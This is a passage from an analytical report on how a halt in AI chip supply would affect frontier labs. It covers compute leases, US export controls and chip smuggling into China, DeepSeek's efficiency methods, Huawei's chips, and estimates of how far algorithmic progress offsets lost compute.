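Google could therefore help DeepMind in a shortage by moving chips from other uses, including its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. In the prospectus for its public share sale, Anthropic warned that its suppliers are also its competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models, so they would lose money if they withheld chips from it. It is hard to say which interest would outweigh the other, and the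 answer could differ between the three companies.

A long lease gives a renter some protection. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, and Anthropic's agreements for capacity starting in 2026 and 2027 last between one and 20 years. Anthropic's leases with SpaceX are much easier to end. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, and after three months either side could leave on 90 days' notice. By October, the agreed price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrived. The 90-day clause remained, but neither side could use it until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

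SpaceX wanted the short rental term. Its lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if Anthropic left, SpaceX could easily rent the chips to others or use them for its own models. SpaceX has a use for them. It said in its May filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting out part of the same complex.

When a company takes back chips it was renting to a rival lab and gives them to its own lab, the gap between the labs changes because one loses compute and the other gains it. Suppose that Anthropic and SpaceXAI had their end-2025 compute, except that Anthropic was also renting Colossus 1 (300,000 H100e). Anthropic would be 20 months ahead of SpaceXAI. If SpaceX took Colossus 1 back for its own lab, the lead would shrink to 9 months.

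Doing this would be expensive for SpaceX, though. Anthropic and Google provide more than half of its revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), and Musk has warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities. A shortage would make both uses of the chips more valuable. If rents rose faster than the expected profits from Grok, SpaceX might rent out even more chips and fall further behind as a developer.

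### Chip designs, undelivered orders and cash

A company that designs its own AI chips doesn't have to compete for Nvidia's, but it still needs a manufacturer. Google's TPUs depend on TSMC just as Nvidia's chips do. Amazon didn't name the manufacturer of its 3-nanometer Trainium3 chip when it introduced the chip in December 2025, but Fortune (2025) noted that Amazon had previously used TSMC, Marvell and Intel for data-center chips. In the Taiwan case, designing its own chips would therefore help a company little unless TSMC favored that company.

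Being able to run on several kinds of chip helps a lab in smaller shocks. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's or AMD's chips. If a defect or an attack took one type out of service, Anthropic could move some work to the others. A lab that had written all its software for one type would probably need months to do the same.

Orders that haven't arrived give a lab the weakest protection against a supply shock. By October 2026, Anthropic had committed $542–567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, including $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. It also plans to lease its own data centers through partners to reduce its dependence on rival clouds. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, identifies one such lease from a supplier's filing, for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, due in 2027 and 2028. These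 contracts might put Anthropic near the front of the line for chips after a disruption in Taiwan, but they can't supply chips that nobody has made. The fastest-growing labs have the most to lose because so much of their planned compute hasn't been built.

Cash would help a lab bid for chips that already exist. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October. Its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If open-market rents rose to 4.7 times their old level, the same compute would cost about $105 billion a year, which Anthropic could pay for a little over a year even without revenue. Its existing leases would presumably keep most of its costs far below that.

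The big cloud companies could spend much more. According to Epoch AI, they already spend most of their operating profits on chips and data centers. In the Taiwan case, much of that money could not go to new chips, so the companies could use it to outbid labs for capacity at smaller clouds or to buy those clouds outright.

### The case that a shock would entrench the leaders

The leading labs hold most of the long-term leases, and the largest cloud companies own most of the chips. When new supply stops, a company with neither leases nor chips has to persuade someone to give up compute while everyone wants more. An outsider with good ideas could normally raise money and buy its own cluster, but in the Taiwan case it could not do so at any ordinary price.

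The 2026 shortage somewhat supports this view. Forecasts in Epoch AI's May newsletter implied that OpenAI and Anthropic would each roughly quadruple their compute during the year, while the world's total compute grew more slowly. But both companies' revenue was rising very fast, so they might have gained as much or more without a shortage.

Revenue could add to the leaders' advantage, because customers can move quickly to a lab that still has capacity. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who paid by usage. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A lab that lost a data center might lose some of its customers within weeks, along with the revenue it needed to replace the data center. Leading labs face this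 risk too, because customers would move to whichever labs had spare chips, and those may not be the labs with the best models.

### The case that followers would catch up

Labs that are behind can gain ground without new chips if the leaders slow down, because researchers publish their methods and take what they know to new employers. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very high pay to join Meta's new lab. Losing a data center would not stop knowledge from spreading in these ways, and might speed it up if researchers left labs that could no longer run their experiments.

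Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread abilities even faster. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon owns far more compute than Moonshot.

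Other measures give somewhat longer gaps:

| Measure | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Raschka, general capability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK government's AI institute, cyber capabilities, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The four-month average comes from Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the cyber estimates come from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All of these figures exclude labs' unreleased models, so the gap to the true frontier is probably longer.

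These gaps did not clearly widen during the 2026 shortage. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in early 2025, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026 and its successor was 64 days behind. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that Kimi K3 and another open model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. But compute was still growing quickly for almost everyone that year, so we don't know how open-model developers would do if that growth stopped.

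How much followers gained would depend on whether they also slowed down. Suppose a follower is 93 days behind and the leader's progress drops to half its usual speed. If the follower keeps its pace, it catches up in about six months. If it also drops to half speed, it needs 186 days to cover the same distance, so the gap in days doubles even though the gap in ability stays the same.

Catching up is easier than overtaking. A follower can copy a method that a leader has shown to work, but once it catches up, it has to run its own experiments, and the leader's larger stock of chips is an advantage again. If leaders publish less, or keep their best models private to save chips, followers would have less to copy.

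A long halt in chip deliveries would probably entrench the labs that lead in compute while narrowing their lead in models. Both effects would be largest in the Taiwan case, which would cut off the normal way for a newcomer to get chips and slow the frontier for about a year. A leading lab might then feel less able to pause for safety work because its lead in models is shrinking, or more secure in pausing because rivals can't easily buy more compute. In the data-center case, the outcome would depend mostly on whose sites are hit.

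### Start-ups and smaller clouds

Start-ups that own no chips would be in the worst position. Many of them rent compute, run open-weight models on it and sell the output. The models are free, but they would be little use to these companies if a shortage left them unable to rent chips. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that these companies are finding it harder to get enough capacity and that some have begun to buy hardware. The business is sizeable. Cloutier and colleagues note that one such company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March.

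Smaller AI clouds, often called neoclouds, could profit or fail. A neocloud with working chips could charge much higher rents as its leases expired, but one that had borrowed to equip a new data center might have loan payments and no chips to rent out. Investors already questioned how many of these companies the market could support, according to The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*. By October 2026, neoclouds were taking short-term loans secured by their hardware. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) gives the example of Nebius, which took a 364-day loan from Citi. Scarcity would raise the value of the chips a neocloud could offer as security, but the company would still have to find a lender when its loan came due.

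### Mergers and shared compute

A neocloud that could not repay its loans would be an obvious acquisition target for a lab or a cloud company, because buying it might be the quickest way to get working chips. The buyer would normally take on its leases too, so it might have to wait to use the chips. A lab with plenty of chips but few customers might also merge with a company in the opposite position. In 2026, SpaceX signed a merger agreement with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, though possibly for reasons unrelated to compute.

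So far, competitors have mostly dealt with scarcity by renting compute to each other. Even Google, the largest owner of AI compute, agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month for roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). Renting lets a lab get chips without giving up its independence or sharing its research, and is much faster than a merger.

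A company can share its chips most easily when it expects to be able to replace them. SpaceX could rent out Colossus 1 while it was still adding chips to Colossus 2. In the Taiwan case, a company that leased chips to a rival could not expect replacements for a year or more. If it still hoped to compete at the frontier, it might refuse even a very high rent. Labs that had given up on the frontier would be the most likely to rent out their chips, which would leave fewer companies training the most capable models.

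## How Chinese AI labs have fared under US chip export controls

Chinese AI developers have been short of advanced chips since October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales to China. Their American rivals could keep buying, so this is the closest real example of a supply shock that hits only one side. Its effects are hard to measure because the rules changed almost every year, many chips reached China anyway, and nobody knows how Chinese labs would have done without the controls.

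### What each rule cut off and what got through

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on October 7, 2022, covering advanced AI chips and some of the equipment for making them. Nvidia and AMD had received notices in late August limiting their exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Some Chinese companies already had stockpiles of chips. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the AI lab DeepSeek, had reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s.

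Nvidia also designed a chip that complied with the rule, the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but exchanged data with neighboring chips less than half as fast. Chinese labs could buy it legally until BIS tightened the rule in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, so it was good for running finished models. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US government began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, so part of the shortage since mid-2025 is due to China's own policy.

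In December 2024, BIS announced new controls on China's own chip industry and added 140 organizations involved in making advanced chips to its trade blacklist, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024).

The next changes both tightened and loosened the controls. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for AI chip exports worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider exports of the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

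Chinese companies could also use chips outside China. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether some had bought Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licenses. In May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance stating that overseas units of Chinese companies needed licenses and that this requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule.

Renting chips was simpler because it was legal. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese lab could therefore train a model in Southeast Asia on Nvidia chips that it could not have imported.

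A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centers that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that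 buyers there will pass them on.

Rented capacity was a large source of compute. The capacity that SemiAnalysis says the new rules freed is equivalent to more than 300,000 H100e.

### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

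Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each probably handled. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of it.

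A few large operations account for most of the known smuggling cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. Trade records also contain a suspicious gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

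### How far behind China is in chips and in models

If the estimated 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China were a third of its total, the country had about 2 million at the end of 2025. That is a tenth of the 20 million sold worldwide, which is consistent with China's 10% share of the AI compute sold since 2022. The United States had 72%, and OpenAI alone was using an estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents.

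China's compute is also spread over smaller sites. Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If its chips worked as efficiently as H100s, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about eight months there, compared with 98 days on 200,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow from the equivalent of 81,000 H100s to only 141,000 by early 2028.

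A 7.2-fold difference in national compute equals about 2.2 years of growth at 2.5-fold a year (ln 7.2 / ln 2.5). Since 2023, however, Chinese models have trailed the best American models by an average of only seven months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, ranging from four to 14 months.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed," according to Business Today (2026), because Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7% in March and the US and China had traded the lead several times since early 2025. On Epoch AI's index, however, American models have held the lead since 2023. A small percentage gap in scores can also correspond to several months of progress. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have trailed by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index since January 2026, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between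 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Even a gap measured in months depends on how analysts define it. Labs release models at irregular intervals and scores rarely match exactly, so an analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the American model that scored just above or just below it. The gap looks shorter with the higher-scoring American model and longer with the lower-scoring one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's results and measure the distance between the curves.

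China was more than two years behind in chips but only seven months behind in models. It is unclear how much the controls contributed to the seven-month gap, because American labs might have led without them, and no series of comparable scores goes back far enough to show whether the gap grew after October 2022.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, became the best-known example of how much a lab could do with limited hardware. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran throughout.

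The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 used little computation for a model of its quality. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations per active parameter per token of text. V3 used 37 billion active parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released five months earlier, took more than 11 times as many, but V3 beat it on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own comparison.

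Four techniques account for much of this efficiency:

1. **Compressed attention memory.** While a language model generates text, it stores a set of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it can refer back to them. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of the model's 61 layers. DeepSeek trained the model to squeeze them into 576 and to work from the compressed version. In 16-bit format, a text of 100,000 tokens then takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 400. An H800 has 80 gigabytes. This saves more when running a model than when training it.

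2. **Mixture-of-experts layers.** In most of V3's layers, a small routing network sends each token to 8 of 256 specialized sub-networks, or "experts," and one further expert processes every token. V3 can therefore store what it has learned in 671 billion parameters but use only 5.5% of them for any one token.

3. **8-bit training.** Most labs then trained with 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and an H800 can process twice as many per second, but its range is so narrow that a few unusually large values can ruin the precision of the rest. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, added up results at higher precision, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model out of 8-bit format. In its tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run.

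4. **Custom communication code.** Experts sit on different chips, so tokens constantly travel between them, and the H800's slow connections made this the obvious bottleneck. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. It arranged the work so that the chips could calculate on one batch while data from another was in transit. It also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores for moving data and programmed them with low-level instructions.

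DeepSeek put the cost of V3 at $5.6 million, which is 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. Its report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and data, and is based on rent rather than the purchase price of the chips. If final runs made up 12% to 23% of DeepSeek's compute spending on research and development, as Denain and Wu found at two other Chinese labs, V3's full compute bill would be $24 million to $47 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The $5.6 million is therefore a fair guide to the cost of repeating the final run, but not to what a new competitor would have to spend to produce a similar model.

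### DeepSeek's 2026 models and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next main model, on April 24, 2026, and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. At the end of July it published an updated V4-Flash, the smaller version. Additional training after the main run made it better at agent tasks and coding, without changing its design or size.

Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but Huawei did not specify which stage. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines leaked remarks that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made to investors in July. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Cunningham calculates that these chips, mostly running V4-Flash, could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day,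 compared with the estimated 3 to 10 trillion that DeepSeek's paid services needed. The Huawei chips could therefore plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the later training, but this does not show that they handled the main training run.

How well an Ascend chip replaces an Nvidia chip depends on the work. Cunningham compares the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's newest design, with Nvidia's GB300:

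| Measure | Ascend chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and speed | about 2 |
| Running models | about 3 |
| Arithmetic speed on paper | about 5 |
| Training frontier models | 8–10 |

Training is the hardest task for Chinese chips because thousands of them have to exchange results constantly. Software is another weakness. Epoch AI describes the chips' programming tools as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training as long as they can get them.

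Chinese labs can nevertheless complete large training runs without Nvidia chips. The delivery company Meituan said in 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham finds this feasible and estimates that the run took about 33 days and used three times as much computation as V3. Meituan appears to have designed the model around the limits of domestic hardware, for example by storing recurring patterns of tokens so that the chips had less to calculate. But LongCat performs below the leading models, and Meituan did not disclose how often the chips failed or how efficiently they ran. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, found that Z.AI (also called Zhipu) was the only notable lab to name Ascend chips in its training documentation, though at least 40% of the top models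 had no sign of what hardware was used to develop them.

Huawei's larger problem is production volume. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's chip production, and the company has got around this partly by using foreign parts. Its leading chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Of the 1.5 million chips expected in 2026, about 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, 750,000 use slower memory that China can make in quantity, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output of compute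 could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei has on paper overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute, because official Nvidia exports stopped after the restrictions on its H20 chip.

### What Chinese developers say about their limits

Liang told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek acknowledged in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models, and attributed this to using less computation in training.

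More specific complaints came after the November 2026 rule. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but one of the sources said the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

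Doubling the time between releases would increase a Chinese lab's average lag, because a model falls further behind every month until its successor appears. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best American models when its weights came out. If every release started two months behind and rivals improved steadily, Moonshot's newest model would be five months behind on average with a six-month interval and eight months behind with a twelve-month one. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

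These statements may exaggerate the harm from the rules. A lab may blame the rules for a late model to hide other problems, and companies that want the rules relaxed benefit from describing the harm. But the labs also have reason to play down the harm to reassure customers and investors, and Moonshot's publicly stated expectation is unflattering to the company.

### Whether scarcity led to better methods

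Many people concluded from V3 that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese labs to invent more efficient methods. The communication code is the best evidence, because DeepSeek wrote it to work around the feature that Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule. LongCat's design also seems to be a response to weaker chips. Z.AI says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also connects China's limited hardware with the spread of compute-efficient open models.

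The other techniques are older. Google researchers described mixture-of-experts layers for language models in 2017 and a simpler way to reduce the memory that attention uses in 2019. Nvidia announced the H100, with built-in support for 8-bit arithmetic, several months before the first controls. Labs with plenty of chips also want efficiency, since it lets them train a better model on the same cluster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3's low cost was in line with how fast training costs were already falling. Amodei supports export controls and runs a competitor, but the dates of the earlier research support his argument. DeepSeek's contribution was to combine and improve these methods at large scale and publish the details. Scarcity probably led DeepSeek to do that work sooner, but it did not make DeepSeek better off, because a lab with the same ideas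 and ten times the chips could have tested more of them.

A third explanation for the small gap in models is that Chinese labs were never as cut off from advanced chips as the rules suggest. V3 was trained on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them and did arithmetic as fast as an H100. Chinese labs could later rent Blackwells abroad or buy smuggled ones.

Chinese labs could also learn from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, which is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities through its own experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to block this, and one source told The Business Times that their increasingly effective safeguards had contributed to the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5. If so, distillation had been making up for some of the compute that Z.AI lacked.

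Leakage and copying probably do more than forced invention to explain why the gap is small. Smuggling alone may have raised China's compute by half, and distillation transfers the results of experiments that Chinese labs could not run. But they cannot explain all of it, because V3's savings in computation were real and other labs could check the methods. Cunningham's view of Huawei's progress seems a reasonable middle position: restrictions raise costs and slow developers down, but increasingly affect how they build models rather than whether they can.

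### Why a sudden cutoff would be different

China's AI compute kept growing under the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute rose from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025. In the one-sided case, new deliveries would stop altogether, and no Chinese lab has yet had to plan a year of work with only the chips it already had.

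The controls also came with warning. Companies stockpiled chips and memory before new rules took effect, and Nvidia had time to design legal alternatives. Labs would get no such notice of an earthquake or a blockade, and would have only the hardware they already had in stock.

Most ways around the controls depended on plentiful supply elsewhere. Smugglers could divert chips, and data centers in Malaysia could rent them out, because TSMC and Nvidia were shipping more every quarter. In the Taiwan case, every other buyer would be competing for the same chips. Chinese labs would also gain less from copying American models, because those models would be improving more slowly too.

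Replacing lost supply can take years. Four years after the first controls, Huawei was making less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, even with strong government support. A one-year shock would end before a similar effort produced much.

Labs could adopt more efficient methods faster than that, but they have already used many of the easy ones. DeepSeek published its compressed attention memory in May 2024, 19 months after the first controls. A lab that lost its chips today could copy V3's techniques immediately, but most frontier labs already use 8-bit training and many use mixture-of-experts layers, so they would need to find other savings to offset a new shock.

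## Whether better algorithms make up for missing compute

Labs that cannot get more chips can look for ways to do more with the ones they have, as DeepSeek did under export controls. If they kept finding improvements at the usual rate, a year without new chips would set AI back by about half a year instead of a full one. But researchers need compute to find and test better methods, so a shortage could also slow this research.

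### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. A new method that matches an old model's score with a third of the operations has the same effect as tripling the number of chips.

For years the standard estimate was that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given performance roughly threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that this requirement had halved about every eight months. The study covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms over the previous decade.

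Newer estimates vary much more widely. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put progress across all stages of development at about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a tenfold estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for only 2.1-fold a year in pretraining.

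The highest figure, 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It is based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. It therefore measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that someone else may already have reached, which is easier than advancing the frontier. A leading lab that lost its chips could not count on improving its own methods 60-fold in a year.

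Comparing individual models can also produce absurd rates of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, warn that a careless analysis could take a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart and extrapolate it to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, over a year.

Better methods also make finished models cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate of 3.2-fold a year for this gain, based on the prices of open-weight models, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8. Threefold is still a reasonable middle value for a rough calculation.

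### What a year without new chips would cost

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If the stock of chips grows by a factor g each year and algorithms improve by a factor a, effective compute grows by g × a. When chip deliveries stop, only the improvement in algorithms is left:

share of the usual pace = ln a / (ln g + ln a)

If physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year (g = 2.5) and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold (a = 3), effective compute normally grows 7.5-fold a year. During a freeze in physical compute, it grows threefold, which is 55% of the usual pace on a log scale (ln 3 / ln 7.5). A one-year freeze delays progress by 45% of a year, or about five and a half months.

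If the freeze also halves the rate of algorithmic progress, methods improve only 1.7-fold over the year (the square root of 3), and effective compute grows at 27% of its usual pace. The freeze then delays progress by almost nine months.

| Algorithmic progress in a normal year | Delay if it continues | Delay if it slows by half |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 6.6 months | 9.3 months |
| 3-fold | 5.5 months | 8.7 months |
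| 10-fold | 3.4 months | 7.7 months |

The delay depends more on whether algorithmic progress slows than on its normal rate. Halving any of these rates adds about three to four months.

In the Taiwan case, the delay shrinks from about 10 months in physical compute to 4.6 months in effective compute if algorithms improve threefold, or to about eight months if algorithmic progress slows by half. In the data-center case, the initial delay shrinks from six weeks to 19 days.

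A frontier lab could lose more time than these figures indicate. If it had planned to make its training runs five times as large over the year but could not enlarge them at all, it would be delayed by about seven months, assuming algorithms improved at their normal rate.

### Why scarcity might speed up the search

In 1932, John Hicks proposed that when one input becomes expensive relative to others, firms look harder for ways to use less of it. Economists call this "induced innovation." When chips are cheap, a method that saves 1% of a lab's compute might not be worth a month of a top researcher's time. If the price of renting chips quadruples, the same saving is worth four times as much.

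In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) suggests that AI researchers with little compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. They might also turn to ideas that take little compute to test and are most useful for small models.

Induced innovation is mainly a theory about the direction of research. A lab that moves researchers to efficiency work takes them off other projects, so its total progress may not rise. Labs also look for ways to save compute even when chips are plentiful. In a one-year shock, a lab might spend much of the year redirecting its research before the new work produced results.

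### Why the search itself needs compute

Researchers have to test new methods, and many ideas fail, but the experiments don't always need many chips. Barnett estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with models trained on a single machine with eight older GPUs.

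Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to develop, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Some of these still needed a large cluster, because a method for coordinating thousands of GPUs is hard to test on only eight of them.

Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the count behind this conclusion covers only the experiments reported in the papers that introduced each method. It leaves out failed attempts, most later tests at larger scale, and the unpublished methods of closed labs. Since labs use far more compute on other research than on final training runs, the omitted work could be large.

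The compute used to develop a typical algorithmic innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued through a freeze, each new innovation would take a growing share of a fixed stock of compute. A big lab could still develop many of them. Barnett's trend implies that the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, less than a thousandth of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

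*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker take this argument furthest. In their model, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Steady progress therefore requires steadily growing compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually halves too.

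Their model can also be used to estimate what a sudden freeze would do. If experimental compute normally grows by a factor g a year and then stays constant for t years,

algorithmic progress as a share of its normal pace = 1 / (1 + λ × t × ln g)

λ measures how much extra experiments help. If doubling experimental compute doubles the rate of progress, λ is 1. In that case, with g = 2.5, progress falls to 52% of its normal pace after one year and 35% after two. Over the first year, algorithms improve 2.2-fold instead of threefold, and the halt sets AI progress back by a little over seven months. So if experiments drive progress, the pace is down by about half at the end of the first year, but the average slowdown over that year is smaller.

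The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked one of its predictions on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where developers had trained several sizes with the same methods. Within each family, the length of tasks a model could complete increased with training compute roughly as they expected. But this check did not test their assumption that experimental compute drives the discovery of new methods.

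### Two opposite answers from the same four labs

If researchers could do without some of their experiments, a lab could make up for lost compute by hiring. How easily one input can replace another is called the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate it for frontier AI research. They start with this equation:

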